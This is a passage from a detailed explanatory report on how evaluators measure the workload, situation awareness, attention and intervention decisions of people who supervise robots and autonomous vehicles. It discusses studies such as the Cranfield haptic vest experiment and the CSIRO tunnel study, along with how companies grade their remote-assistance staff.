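| Frustration | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Total | 300 | 15 | 980 |

The unweighted score is 300/6 = 50, and the weighted score is 980/15, or about 65. They differ mainly because the unweighted average includes physical demand, which hardly matters at a desk. Either version can be used to compare two interfaces, as long as both interfaces are scored the same way.

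The six scales can overlap in what they measure. Durso and colleagues found that instructors' ratings for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure and effort were almost interchangeable, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.95. They concluded that the questionnaire measures two things, workload and people's opinion of their own performance, at least when people fill it in once at the end. An evaluator should therefore be cautious about concluding that an interface has reduced time pressure in particular.

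A rating at the end of a shift also obscures the worst moments, such as a swarm commander's brief overloads. Asking more often helps, but each questionnaire interrupts the supervisor's work.

### Secondary tasks and signals from the body

Evaluators can also give supervisors a second, less important task, such as pressing a key whenever a light comes on, and measure how their performance on it changes. If their reaction time rises from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds when a fifth robot joins the team, the robot has used up capacity they previously had to spare. This method can distinguish two interfaces even when people make no mistakes with either, because one may leave them enough attention for an emergency and the other may not.

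A second task measures workload only if it competes with the first for the same capacity. The psychologist Christopher Wickens proposed that tasks interfere less when they use different senses, so a listening task may not show that a supervisor has too much to watch. The second task also adds work, and some people will attend to it at the expense of the robots. Evaluators can partly avoid this by timing something supervisors already do, such as replying to routine messages.

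Heart rate and pupil size can be recorded continuously without questioning the supervisor. Both change with mental effort, but also with many other things. Pupils widen in dim light, and the brightness of a supervisor's screens keeps changing. Heart rate rises with stress and movement. It also takes time to settle, so it may help show how hard a supervisor worked over a shift, but it shows very little about a remote-assistance request that takes seconds.

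In the 2017 dissertation *Effect of Interface Design on Cognitive Workload in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Zhang assigned each of 48 people to one of three versions of a drone-control interface: a baseline, one with better usability and one with worse. Across several measures, the better version produced the lowest workload, and it still worked well when Zhang made the task more demanding. Blink duration also differed between the versions and correlated with how well people answered questions about the state of the system. Blink duration is therefore useful for comparing interfaces, but a change in it could reflect workload, awareness or both.

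Heart measures are just as ambiguous. *Measuring Situation Awareness* mentions three studies that compared them with SAGAT, and in two of them, people with higher heart rates had better awareness. But heart measures also vary with workload, so a rising heart rate might mean that a supervisor has noticed a problem or can no longer keep up. Recordings of brain activity agreed with question-based awareness scores in all three studies that tested them, which is promising but limited evidence. Eye tracking, which shows where people look, mainly measures perception.

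### The Cranfield experiment

A recent experiment shows how much the choice of instrument matters. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether a vibrating vest helps people monitor a driverless car and a drone. Eighteen students and research staff at Cranfield University in England, aged 24 to 35, used screens alone, the vest alone, and both together.

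Each trial began with about ten seconds of uneventful travel. A sound then announced a hazard, and up to three other vehicles converged on the participant's own at 15 metres per second from about 50 metres away. They could come from eight positions around the car in the ground trials and from 14 positions at three heights in the air trials. The screens showed views from four cameras. The vest vibrated for one second per hazard, at a spot that matched the hazard's direction, and in the air trials the front of the vest indicated whether the hazard was above or below.

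Participants pressed a key when they felt sure of what had happened. They then reported the number, location and order of the hazards, and filled in SART and NASA-TLX. Everyone completed three trials under each of the six combinations of vehicle and display. This version of SART has ten items, each rated on a ten-point scale, so its scores are not comparable with those from RoboFlag.

| Vehicle | Display | Self-rated awareness (SART) | Workload (NASA-TLX) |
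|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Screens | 21.28 | 4.74 |
| Car | Vest | 23.69 | 4.64 |
| Car | Both | 25.45 | 4.81 |
| Drone | Screens | 15.98 | 5.44 |
| Drone | Vest | 21.52 | 5.53 |
| Drone | Both | 21.52 | 5.79 |

People rated their awareness lower and their workload higher with the drone than with the car. They also rated their awareness about three-quarters of a standard deviation higher with the vest alone than with the screens alone (p = 0.007). Adding the screens to the vest did not significantly change the overall awareness score. Workload did not differ significantly between the displays.

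Wang and colleagues concluded that vibration alone is "sufficient for hazard awareness" and could reduce supervisors' dependence on visual displays. This conclusion depends heavily on whether a higher SART score means better awareness.

### Better awareness or only a better score?

The SART score can rise because people understand more, have more attention available, or find the situation less demanding. The published averages show how much each contributed. The score is the sum of three Understanding items and four Supply items, minus three Demand items, so a one-point fall in the average Demand rating raises it by three points. The gains over screens alone, averaged over the car and the drone, break down as follows.

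| Display | From lower Demand | From higher Supply | From higher Understanding | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vest alone | 2.3 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| Screens and vest | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 4.9 |

With the vest alone, more than half of the gain came from lower Demand. The Demand items concern how unstable, complex and variable the situation is. Someone with four camera views sees a lot of movement, while someone with blank screens feels at most three vibrations, so the situation can easily seem simpler even though the hazards are the same. A supervisor interface that showed a frozen video of a quiet street could get a good awareness score for the same reason.

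Understanding, the part of SART closest to what most people mean by awareness, did not rise significantly with the vest alone (p = 0.092), though with only 18 people, a real improvement could have gone undetected. Understanding was significantly higher with the vest and screens together than with either alone. These results are better evidence for adding a vest to the screens than for replacing the screens with one.

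Other research also supports separating SART's parts. Wang and colleagues cite a study of licensed control room operators in which Demand and Supply ratings grouped statistically with NASA-TLX's mental demand, time pressure and effort scales, while Understanding formed its own group. SART's formula therefore mixes workload ratings into an awareness score. In the Cranfield data, Demand correlated with NASA-TLX under all six conditions, with coefficients between 0.55 and 0.90. The researchers interpreted this as a stable link between awareness and workload, but it may arise partly because the two questionnaires contain similar questions.

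Overlap with workload can't be the whole explanation, though. With the drone, Demand fell from 5.76 to 4.67 when people switched from the screens to the vest, while their workload stayed about the same. Perhaps the situation seemed simpler but interpreting the vibrations took effort.

Supply causes a different problem, because a display can raise the awareness score by forcing people to concentrate, provided that Demand rises less than Supply. Supply was higher with the drone than with the car, probably because people concentrate more when a task is hard, and concentration is one of the Supply items. With screens alone, the higher Supply added more than two points to the drone's awareness score.

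After every trial, participants reported the number, positions and order of the hazards. The most direct test would be to check these reports against the correct answers in the simulator, but the paper gives no accuracy figures for them. If people located the hazards more accurately with the vest alone than with the screens, that would be good evidence of better perception. If they were less accurate but felt more aware, the vest would have made them overconfident.

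Even accurate reports would not show that touch works better than sight. The simulation made the vest vibrate for each approaching vehicle, whereas people using the screens had to find the vehicles in the camera views. A fairer visual display would have marked the hazards with arrows. A real vest would also depend on the machine's sensors, and a supervisor with the screens off could not spot a vehicle that the sensors missed.

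The experiment also differs from a supervisor's job. A sound announced every hazard, so participants never had to notice one unprompted, and they never had to intervene. The vest may well help someone who is looking elsewhere, but testing that would require a hazard that arrives unannounced after a long quiet period.

### Does better awareness lead to better performance?

Evaluators usually measure awareness because they expect aware supervisors to do better. Bakdash and five colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory (2021) tested this by pooling 678 results from 77 papers. The average correlation between awareness and performance was 0.26. If both follow a normal distribution, about 58% of people with above-average awareness would also perform above average, compared with 50% if there were no connection.

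The results also varied widely, and the plausible range for individual correlations was −0.15 to 0.60. Awareness scores are a fairly good guide to performance in some settings, but in others people with better scores do slightly worse. A newer meta-analysis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), pooled 265 results from 87 studies and described the association as moderately positive.

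Endsley's own review reported much stronger correlations, averaging 0.46. *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) reports that she averaged only the correlations that were statistically significant or nearly so, on the grounds that not every kind of awareness is relevant to every kind of performance. When Bakdash and colleagues included all 241 correlations from 38 of the papers she reviewed, the average fell to 0.29.

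The critics are right, because half of the papers had 24 participants or fewer, and in such small samples a correlation has to be large to reach significance. Discarding the nonsignificant ones therefore guarantees a high average, even if the true link is weak. Endsley's point about relevance is sensible, but researchers need to decide which kinds of awareness are relevant before they see the results.

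The link is weak partly because performance also depends on skill, the quality of the controls and luck, and partly because of measurement error. *Measuring Situation Awareness* found little evidence that awareness measures give consistent scores, and an inconsistent measure makes any correlation look weaker than it is. The Army researchers' figure is therefore a better guide to what an evaluator can expect from these instruments than to how much awareness itself matters to performance.

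The kind of awareness matters too. Durso and colleagues counted the control actions each instructor still had to perform when a scenario ended, with fewer meaning more efficient work. Instructors who correctly answered more SAGAT questions about the future had fewer actions left, but those who correctly answered more questions about the present had more left. The four instructors who did well on the present and poorly on the future averaged 24 remaining actions, while the two who showed the opposite pattern averaged 8.

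These results are weak evidence, because the groups had only four and two people, and someone guessing on a topic's three two-choice questions would get all three right one time in eight. The SART ratings were consistent with them, however, as instructors who rated their Understanding more highly also had more actions left. Something similar could easily happen with robots. A supervisor absorbed in freeing one stuck robot while three others head for the same blocked pavement could answer every question about the stuck one, and would get full marks from an evaluator who asked only about the present.

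The instructors also had to spot planted errors, such as a pilot repeating an instruction incorrectly, and they detected only about half. None of the awareness measures predicted how many errors an instructor would catch when working alone. This was a weak test, with only 12 people and four errors each. Still, it is a reason for evaluators to plant problems in a simulation and record who notices them, even when everyone's awareness scores are high.

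## Observing supervisors at work

Suppose an evaluator plants a fault in a simulation and the supervisor takes 33 seconds to respond. SAGAT might show that she knew about the fault, and NASA-TLX that she felt busy, but neither would explain the delay. She may have noticed the fault at once but finished something more urgent first, looked at it without realising what it was, or searched the wrong screen. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, so evaluators watch or record her work to find out which is correct.

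### Coding an incident

Observers first need a task analysis, which breaks the job into steps small enough to see. Helping a stopped robot might consist of noticing the stop, opening the robot's camera view, finding the cause, choosing a remedy, sending it, and checking that the robot moves. For each step, observers write a code, which is a short label with a rule for when to apply it. "Opens a robot's view and closes it without sending anything" is a better code than "looks confused" because two observers will disagree about whether a supervisor looks confused.

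Here is an invented log for someone supervising six delivery robots. It combines the robots' software log, a screen recording, sound and an eye tracker. Time starts when robot 5 stops at a kerb ramp that a van is blocking.

| Time | Robots | Supervisor | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Robot 5 stops and its tile turns amber | Is typing an instruction to robot 2 | Busy with another robot |
| 9 s | | Looks at robot 5's tile for 0.4 s, then back at robot 2 | First look |
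| 21 s | Robot 2 moves off | Opens robot 5's view | Selection |
| 21–33 s | | Looks at the fault list for 9 s and the front camera for 3 s | Diagnosis |
| 33 s | | Tells robot 5 to try again | Intervention, ineffective |
| 41 s | Robot 5 tries the ramp and stops again | Says "Oh, it's the van" | Diagnosis corrected |
| 48 s | | Sends a route to the next ramp | Intervention, effective |
| 53 s | Robot 5 moves off | Is already looking at robot 3 | Recovery not checked |

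The software log alone would show a slow response followed by a wrong one. The full log shows that the supervisor spent the first 21 seconds on another robot, so a second supervisor might have shortened that delay. A display problem explains the next 12 seconds. The front camera showed the van, but the supervisor spent three-quarters of that time on a fault list that evidently didn't mention it.

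The glance at 9 seconds is harder to interpret. She may have understood that robot 5 had stopped and decided to leave it, or she may only have seen something turn amber. The evaluator can play the recording back and ask her. All the clocks also have to agree. If the eye tracker's clock ran ten seconds behind the robots' log, the data would show her looking at robot 5 before it stopped.

Coders make mistakes too, so a second person should code part of the recording independently. Percentage agreement makes coders look better than they are when one code is very common. Suppose two coders label 100 clips as "attentive" or "distracted". They agree that 85 are attentive and 5 are distracted, and they disagree about 10, five in each direction. They agree on 90% of the clips, but each of them used "attentive" 90 times, so they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A statistic called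 Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here the coders agreed on only 5 of the 15 clips that either of them called distracted, so a study of distraction would need a clearer rule for what counts as distracted.

### Choosing which moments to review

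Coding an hour of video can take several hours, so evaluators often concentrate on critical incidents. In *Evaluation of Human-Robot Interaction Awareness in Search and Rescue*, Scholtz, Young and colleagues studied a robot rescue competition and defined a critical incident as any situation in which the robot could damage itself, the victim or the environment. This definition includes near misses, which gives evaluators far more to study than actual damage alone. Coders must judge what could have happened, so agreement between them matters here as well.

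That definition suits a robot in rubble better than a robotaxi. When a passenger is stuck in a safely parked car for twenty minutes, nothing is at risk of damage, but the service has still failed, and an evaluator would want a code for that.

Reviewing only incidents can also mislead. If supervisors were looking at another screen before eight out of ten incidents, that doesn't suggest the screen was at fault if they look at it 80% of the time anyway. Evaluators need to compare incidents with ordinary moments, preferably with the same number of robots and at the same time of day.

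### Operator teams at the DARPA Robotics Challenge

Competitions let observers compare many interfaces on the same tasks. In December 2013, DARPA held trials in Florida for humanoid robots that might one day work in disaster areas. The robots had to perform tasks such as opening doors and closing valves while their operators worked out of sight over a deliberately poor communication link. Each team designed its own way to control its robot.

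For *Analysis of Human-Robot Interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Trials* (2015), Holly Yanco and colleagues observed eight teams that had agreed to take part. Some observers stood on the field with the robots and others sat in the control rooms, so the researchers could match what a robot did with what its operators were doing and saying. They recorded critical incidents and utterances, and classified each team by its number of operators, its control methods and how much the operators had to interact with the robot. The official subtasks existed to award points, so the researchers divided every task into subtasks of their own. That way they could distinguish a team that spent most of its time lining the robot up with a door handle from one that couldn't get through the doorway, even if both scored the same.

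Teams tended to do better with fewer operators, more automation and more sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors in one picture. An operator who sees laser measurements drawn over the camera image doesn't have to match two displays mentally.

The finding about fewer operators does not show that a weak team would improve by cutting operators, because a team with a capable robot both needs fewer people to run it and scores more points. With eight teams, the researchers could not separate the effect of the interface from the effects of robot quality and practice.

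Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017) reached a more qualified conclusion in a larger study of the 2015 finals, *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*. They correlated each team's methods with its task attempts, times and critical incidents. Success was associated with a combination of characteristics, including a good balance between what the operator and the robot could each do. Sensor fusion helped again, particularly when operators had several fused views and could change the frame of reference, for example from the robot's own viewpoint to one outside it.

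The sensor fusion finding deserves the most confidence, since it appeared in both studies and has an obvious explanation. But many of these operators had helped build the systems they were using, and they worked in short, intense runs in front of an audience, so their performance is a poor guide to how hired staff would cope with an unfamiliar interface on an ordinary night.

### Measuring where supervisors look

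An eye tracker estimates where on a screen someone is looking. Gaze rests on one spot for a moment (a fixation), then jumps to another (a saccade). Evaluators divide the screen into areas, such as one for each robot, and calculate two main measures. Time to first fixation is how long the supervisor takes to look at the relevant area after an event. Dwell time is how long the gaze stays there. In the log above, the time to first fixation was 9 seconds, and the dwell time on the front camera during diagnosis was 3 seconds.

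Gaze measures depend on what counts as a look. Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, required the gaze to stay on a camera view for at least 100 milliseconds, or six readings from a tracker that takes 60 a second. If someone looks at view A, crosses view B in 80 milliseconds and settles on view C, they record a shift from A to C. This is sensible because the eyes have to cross B to reach C. But a different threshold would change the counts, so studies with different thresholds may report different figures for how often supervisors check their robots.

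A long dwell is also ambiguous, because the supervisor may be interested in what she sees, unable to understand it, or thinking about something else. Zhou and colleagues' tool, Attune, addresses this by having people explain their own shifts of gaze.

### Attune and the reasons for a glance

Attune recorded the gaze of twelve people, none of them experienced robot operators, as each watched eight minutes of prerecorded video of two robots. The robots were working in a kitchen or living room or searching a hallway for a missing person, and each had three camera views. Attune then picked gaze shifts between views from the last five minutes, when the viewers had settled down and their memories were fresher. For each shift, the viewers watched a replay that began five seconds earlier, wrote why they had left one view and why they had gone to the other, marked the shift as deliberate or as a reaction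 to something, and rated how clearly they remembered it. A language model then grouped these explanations into patterns, such as leaving a view once the robot has put an object down, and the viewers corrected the patterns.

To find out which activities drew people's eyes from one robot to the other, Zhou and colleagues calculated an attraction score:

attraction = share of gaze shifts that arrive during an activity / share of time the activity takes up

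An activity's score is its share of people's attention shifts to a robot divided by its share of the session time. If a robot spends 10% of the session reaching for objects and 25% of the shifts occur during that time, reaching scores 2.5. Precise work with the gripper scored above 1. Driving around and standing idle scored below 1, so people looked over at a robot less often during these activities than their duration would predict.

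This is awkward for supervision, because a robot that needs help has often stopped moving. One viewer described getting bored when a robot was stuck and paying attention again when it seemed to discover something. These viewers had no duty to help the robots, and a real supervisor would presumably care more about a stopped one. Still, the result is a reason to give stopped robots a distinct signal instead of relying on someone to notice them.

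The tool is meant to produce a personal attention profile, which designers could use to adapt robots' behaviour to their operator. The data give this idea mixed support. Zhou and colleagues measured how far people agreed about which actions drew their gaze, using a statistic that runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1. It was 0.24 across all twelve people and between 0.54 and 0.70 within each group of four who watched the same scenario. Smaller groups get higher values by chance, but the difference remains after correcting for this. Converting the values to average correlations between pairs of people gives about 0.17 overall and 0.39 to 0.60 within groups. What people looked at therefore depended heavily on the scene, and a profile from a kitchen might not apply in a hallway. Zhou and colleagues conclude that these profiles are not stable personal traits.

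The explanations are uncertain too. Several viewers were unsure whether they were remembering their reasons or inventing plausible ones after seeing how the clip turned out. One worried that the tool "makes me fake remember". The researchers had also asked everyone to talk to the robots to stay engaged, which may have changed where they looked and left one person less able to recall why they looked there. Asking for reasons during the task would have been worse, since it would have interrupted the behaviour under study.

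Attune is useful for generating ideas about an interface, and its users rated their summaries helpful (5.92 out of 7 on average). The researchers have not yet checked how accurate the language model's annotations are, or whether an interface built from a profile helps anyone supervise better.

### Looking without understanding

Even a perfect record of gaze would not prove that a supervisor understood an event. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for small growths. The last scan contained an inserted picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of a typical growth. Twenty radiologists did not report the gorilla, although the eye tracker showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it.

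These experts missed the gorilla while doing their own job because they were searching for something else. A supervisor checking whether a road is clear of cars could similarly look at a fallen power line without noticing it. Drivers supervising a partly automated car have also hit obstacles they were looking at.

Evaluators can also wrongly conclude that someone missed something because they didn't look at it. People can notice movement or a change of colour at the edge of their vision, and they can hear an alarm while looking elsewhere. So a missing fixation is reasonable evidence that someone didn't read a number, but weaker evidence that they didn't notice a flashing tile.

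Gaze is most informative when combined with a response that requires understanding. A supervisor who looks at a blocked ramp on the display and then sends the robot another way has probably understood the problem, while one who looks at it and tells the robot to try again probably hasn't. If she never looks at the ramp, designers should make it easier to find before improving how the display explains the blockage.

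### Attention over a long shift

Most of the studies so far lasted minutes, but supervisors work for hours. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth tested how well people keep watch over long periods because the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines. People watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and pressed a key when it occasionally made a double step. Over two hours they missed more and more double steps, a decline known as the vigilance decrement. Most of the drop came after the first half hour. An evaluator who looks for this decline should also count false alarms, because people who become reluctant to report anything will miss more even if they see just as well.

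Watching a pointer is much more monotonous than supervising vehicles, which do different things. Mary Cummings, who worked on both the MIT drone study and the study of robot teams with Crandall, tested something closer to the real job in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013). She and three colleagues had 30 people each supervise four simulated vehicles for four hours. The vehicles planned most of their own work as they looked for targets, but a person could improve on their plans. The system needed the person's input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the group.

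The researchers filmed the sessions and coded attention as directed at the task, divided between the task and something else, or distracted. People were distracted almost half the time, and they became less able to stay focused on the task as the hours passed.

Surprisingly, some distracted supervisors still performed well. The best performer paid attention for most of the session, but the second best scored only 1% lower despite being distracted for almost a third of it. He switched back to the task often enough to help when needed. Four of the top five were distracted more than a third of the time.

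Total time distracted is a poor measure on its own. A supervisor who looks away for 20 seconds in every minute is distracted a third of the time, and so is one who looks away for 20 minutes in every hour. The first will look back within 20 seconds of any event, but the second could leave a robot stuck for 20 minutes. Evaluators should report how long each distraction lasts, especially the longest ones.

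The finding about periodic switching also depends on what was at stake. A person who returns every few minutes can correct a search plan, but can't stop a car that is about to hit someone. The finding also rests on a handful of high scorers, and the volunteers had only one long session, whereas boredom in a job builds up over months. The experiment supports giving supervisors something useful to do during quiet periods and calling them back with an alarm, but not letting someone read a book while responsible for an emergency stop.

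Safety drivers, who sit in a test vehicle and take over when its software fails, have that responsibility. For *Work with AI and Work for AI*, Chu and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 of them about their work, which often meant long hours with unreliable software in real traffic. The drivers described learning where the software tended to fail and adjusting their expectations. That knowledge would be hard to code from a video, because a driver who expects trouble at the next junction may look no different from one who doesn't. Like self-ratings, though, interviews miss lapses that people never noticed, and drivers may also keep quiet about lapses that could get them fired.

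Remote assistants who only answer requests are less exposed to the vigilance decrement because the machine alerts them, but they still have to think clearly at the end of a shift. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts, three times as long as the sessions in the boredom experiment.

### How companies grade their staff

The letters to Senator Markey describe what companies record and how they evaluate those records. Interiano, who signed Aurora's reply, wrote that recording begins as soon as a specialist opens the remote-assistance tool and that each session is linked to the specialist's user ID.

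| Company | How it assesses remote staff | Hours and breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Records every session; uses performance metrics for staff and tools | 12-hour shifts, 3 or 4 days a week; lunch and other breaks |
| May Mobility | Records screens throughout the shift; managers watch in real time and review a database of interactions | About 7 hours of active work; 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked |
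| Motional | Measures successful completion and the time to connect and resolve a request | Not given |
| Tesla | Audits selected sessions weekly; team leads judge randomly chosen cases | 7.5 hours in the seat; two 15-minute breaks and lunch |
| Waymo | Measures correctness and handling time; reviews sampled events | 9-hour shifts; agents can log out when tired |
| Zoox | Supervisors monitor in real time; tests and audits | Regular breaks and lunch |

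Nuro mentions performance monitoring and detailed logs but gives no measures.

The companies also respond differently to mistakes. Waymo immediately withdraws an agent's certification and requires remedial training. Tesla takes people off active duty for coaching if an audit reveals a gap in their knowledge. May Mobility turns badly handled sessions into training simulations, and can dismiss people whose errors persist or are severe enough. Aurora investigates how the error arose and may change the tool or the procedure. Aurora's approach is the most useful for evaluating an interface, because when many people make the same mistake on the same screen, retraining them doesn't fix the screen.

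Tesla says its software can detect inattention but doesn't say how. If the software uses gaze, it has the weakness described above and could pass someone who is looking at the screen but thinking about something else. If it uses mouse movements, it could flag someone who is studying a difficult scene without moving the mouse. An evaluator would want to know how often it misses inattention and how often it flags people who are paying attention.

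Waymo also invited the certification company TÜV SÜD to observe one of its remote-assistance sites. In 2025, TÜV SÜD spent several days there watching training and daily operations. According to Waymo's letter, the audit confirmed that its practices follow the AVSC guidance. An outside audit is better than self-assessment, but following a recommended procedure is different from spotting what is wrong in a camera image, and the letter gives no results on how well staff spot such problems.

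### What the grades can miss

Correctness and handling time are worth measuring, but an agent can score well on both without examining the scene. Suppose the driving software proposes a plan with each request, and 98% of its plans are right. An agent who approves every plan within two seconds would score 98% on correctness. An agent who examines each scene might catch most of the bad plans and score 99%, but would take much longer. To tell the two agents apart, the company would have to score responses to the bad plans separately, or plant bad plans in a simulation.

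Random audits are unlikely to find rare errors. If an agent gives one wrong answer in 1,000, a reviewer who checks 50 random sessions has only about a 5% chance of seeing a mistake. Even 300 checks without an error are consistent with an error rate of up to about 1%. Reviewers would learn more by also checking sessions in which something unusual happened, such as when the vehicle rejected the suggestion or repeated its request a few seconds later. They would still need random sessions to estimate how common errors are.

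The vehicle's safeguards can also hide mistakes. If an agent suggests a path through a cyclist and the car rejects it, the trip continues without harm, and completion rates and crash reports would not show the error. Reviewers should grade each decision before seeing the outcome, because they may judge the same decision more harshly after a near miss than after an uneventful trip.

Finally, session records begin when someone opens a session, so they omit cases where a vehicle should have sent a request for help but didn't. To find those cases, a company has to search the vehicles' logs for hard braking, long stops and complaints from riders, then check whether the vehicle sent a request.

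### The effects of being watched

People may work differently when they know someone is watching. An agent whose manager is standing behind her will probably check every camera, so real-time observation is a better test of what she can do than of what she usually does. Continuous recording is less conspicuous, and people may get used to it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid et al., 2022) pooled 94 samples of workers and found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and some evidence that it increases stress. Workers viewed monitoring more favorably when employers were open about it and kept it less intrusive. Few of those workers did anything like remote assistance, where a recording may also be the only way to reconstruct an accident.

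The consequences attached to a measure probably matter more than the camera. Agents who lose their certification after any mistake have a reason not to report the mistakes nobody else noticed, which are the ones an evaluator most needs to hear about. Tesla does not require people to keep working if they report fatigue, but it may dismiss those it finds drowsy. This encourages people to speak up early if they trust that they will be allowed to stop. Aurora promises not to retaliate against anyone who reports fatigue or a safety concern.

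Eye tracking makes privacy a greater concern because it records what catches a person's attention, including things they did not choose to look at. Zhou and colleagues warn that employers could reuse the data for workplace surveillance. They recommend stating in advance what the data are for and who may see them, limiting how long they are kept and how widely raw gaze video is shared, and deleting the data after the calibration session.

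Recordings also capture people outside the control room. May Mobility says that once a session ends, it does not keep the raw data vehicles streamed to its agents, but it records the agents' screens throughout their shifts. Those recordings presumably include at least some of the street scenes the agents saw, which makes them useful for judging an agent's decision but also means that pedestrians can appear in a staff training file.

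## When supervisors intervene and whether their decision is right

Recordings show what a supervisor did, but to judge whether her decision was right, an evaluator also has to know what the situation called for, because leaving a robot alone is the right decision most of the time. She can miss a necessary intervention or make an unnecessary one, and a change that reduces one kind of error often increases the other.

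### Intervention as signal detection

Signal detection theory, which researchers developed in the 1950s for work on radar and hearing, sorts decisions into four outcomes.

| | Supervisor intervenes | Supervisor leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Robot needs help | Hit | Miss |
| Robot doesn't need help | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The theory assumes that every situation gives the supervisor some evidence of trouble. A stuck robot usually gives more than a working one, but the two overlap, since a working robot may pause at a junction and a stuck one may spin its tracks and look busy. The supervisor intervenes when the evidence exceeds her threshold. Her sensitivity, d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average evidence from the two kinds of robot, in standard deviations. Her criterion, c, is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. If H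 is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. A supervisor with 90% hits and 10% false alarms has a d′ of 1.28 + 1.28, or about 2.56, and a criterion of 0.

Now suppose real problems become rare and she grows reluctant to act, which moves her criterion to 0.5. Then z(H) is 1.28 − 0.5 = 0.78, so her hit rate falls to 78% and her miss rate rises from 10% to about 22%. She can still tell a stuck robot from a working one as well as before. The third row of the following table shows a different problem with the same miss rate.

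| Situation | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Quiet month | 78% | 3.7% | 2.56 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary month, blurred camera | 78% | 10% | 2.05 | 0.25 |

A sharper picture would help the supervisor when the camera is blurred, but it would help less in the quiet month, when she needs a reason to act on what she already sees. An evaluator who counted only missed interventions could not distinguish between these two causes.

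Reluctance isn't always a mistake. If 10 of every 1,000 situations are real problems, a criterion of 0 produces 99 needless interventions and one miss, and a criterion of 0.5 produces 37 needless interventions and about two misses. The better choice depends on what each error costs. If p is the share of situations that are real problems, the best criterion is

c = ln[(1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / d′

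With these numbers, a criterion of 0.5 is best if a miss does about 27 times as much harm as a false alarm, and a criterion of 0 is best if it does about 100 times as much. A needless stop wastes a few seconds on an empty pavement but can cause a crash on a motorway, so the same supervisor may need different criteria on different roads.

These formulas assume that both kinds of evidence follow normal curves with the same spread. They also require situations that an evaluator can count, which continuous monitoring doesn't provide. If a supervisor intervenes needlessly once in an hour, her false-alarm rate is 0.3% when the evaluator divides the hour into 10-second windows and 1.7% with one-minute windows. Remote assistance is easier to score because each request is a separate decision. In both cases, the evaluator has to decide how late a correct intervention can come and still count as a hit,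 and that cutoff depends on the distribution of response times.

### The CSIRO tunnel study

A supervisor can score a hit by stepping in at the right moment and still give the wrong instruction. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) measured timing and quality separately. In the study, 27 people from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and Monash University supervised a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnels. The robot eventually got stuck in three of them, and in the other it chose a long passage it had already explored instead of a short new one.

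Participants could help the robot by placing a waypoint, a point on the map for it to drive to. The robot's movements came from a recording, so everyone saw the same events until they intervened. Intervening ended the run, and the researchers later simulated what the robot would have done with that waypoint. They measured the timing of each intervention against a baseline of 10 seconds after the robot became stuck at the planned failure point.

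The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and five experienced participants, who acted closer to the planned failures. Novices mentioned obvious signs, such as a robot stopped near a wall. More experienced participants gave the robot time to recover, and one intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds because that was sometimes enough.

Novices may have been worse at recognising trouble, or they may have had the same evidence but a lower criterion for intervening. The study can't separate these explanations because all four tunnels contained a failure, so leaving the robot alone throughout was never correct. The baseline is also a judgement by the people who designed the tunnels, so someone who sensibly waits 20 seconds is counted as 10 seconds late.

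The difference is less certain than the published statistics suggest. The analysis has 96 error degrees of freedom, which equals the 108 runs (27 people in four tunnels) minus the 12 combinations of tunnel and experience level. This suggests the researchers treated each person's four runs as if they came from four different people. But someone who steps in early in one tunnel will probably do so in the next, so a comparison of experience levels should rest on differences between people, with 27 − 3 = 24 degrees of freedom. On that basis, a correlation of only about 0.2 between one person's runs would make the effect of experience on timing nonsignificant.

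Another problem with the waypoint analysis is that its effect size for the tunnels is about half of what its test statistic implies. Because of this, and because only five participants were experienced, the study is better for suggesting what to measure than for ranking novices and experts.

### Interventions that don't help

The later simulations are the most useful part of the design because they compare each intervention with what the robot would have achieved alone:

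benefit = result with the intervention − result without it

The robot explored more of the tunnels when experienced or intermediate participants intervened than it did by itself. Novices' interventions did not significantly increase the area covered, and some reduced it. In one tunnel, novices and intermediates sent the robot into a narrow passage without recognising that it would have trouble there. Yet novices were the most confident in their interventions, with an average rating of 7.0 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for experienced participants and 4.2 for intermediates. Only 19 people answered that question, but a supervisor's confidence evidently cannot replace measuring the result.

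The comparison with the robot is weaker than the comparison between groups of people. The degrees of freedom are again 96, which is consistent with a single robot run in each tunnel. Real robots vary from run to run, so an evaluator should simulate the unaided robot many times before calling an intervention harmful.

In the tunnel where the robot chose the wrong branch, it did better alone than with human help. It made this mistake near the end of the mission, and only a few people noticed and corrected it. The limit of one intervention per run probably contributed to this result, because anyone who had acted on an earlier hesitation could not correct the real mistake. A supervisor at work could send a second waypoint, so the study probably overstates the harm of intervening early.

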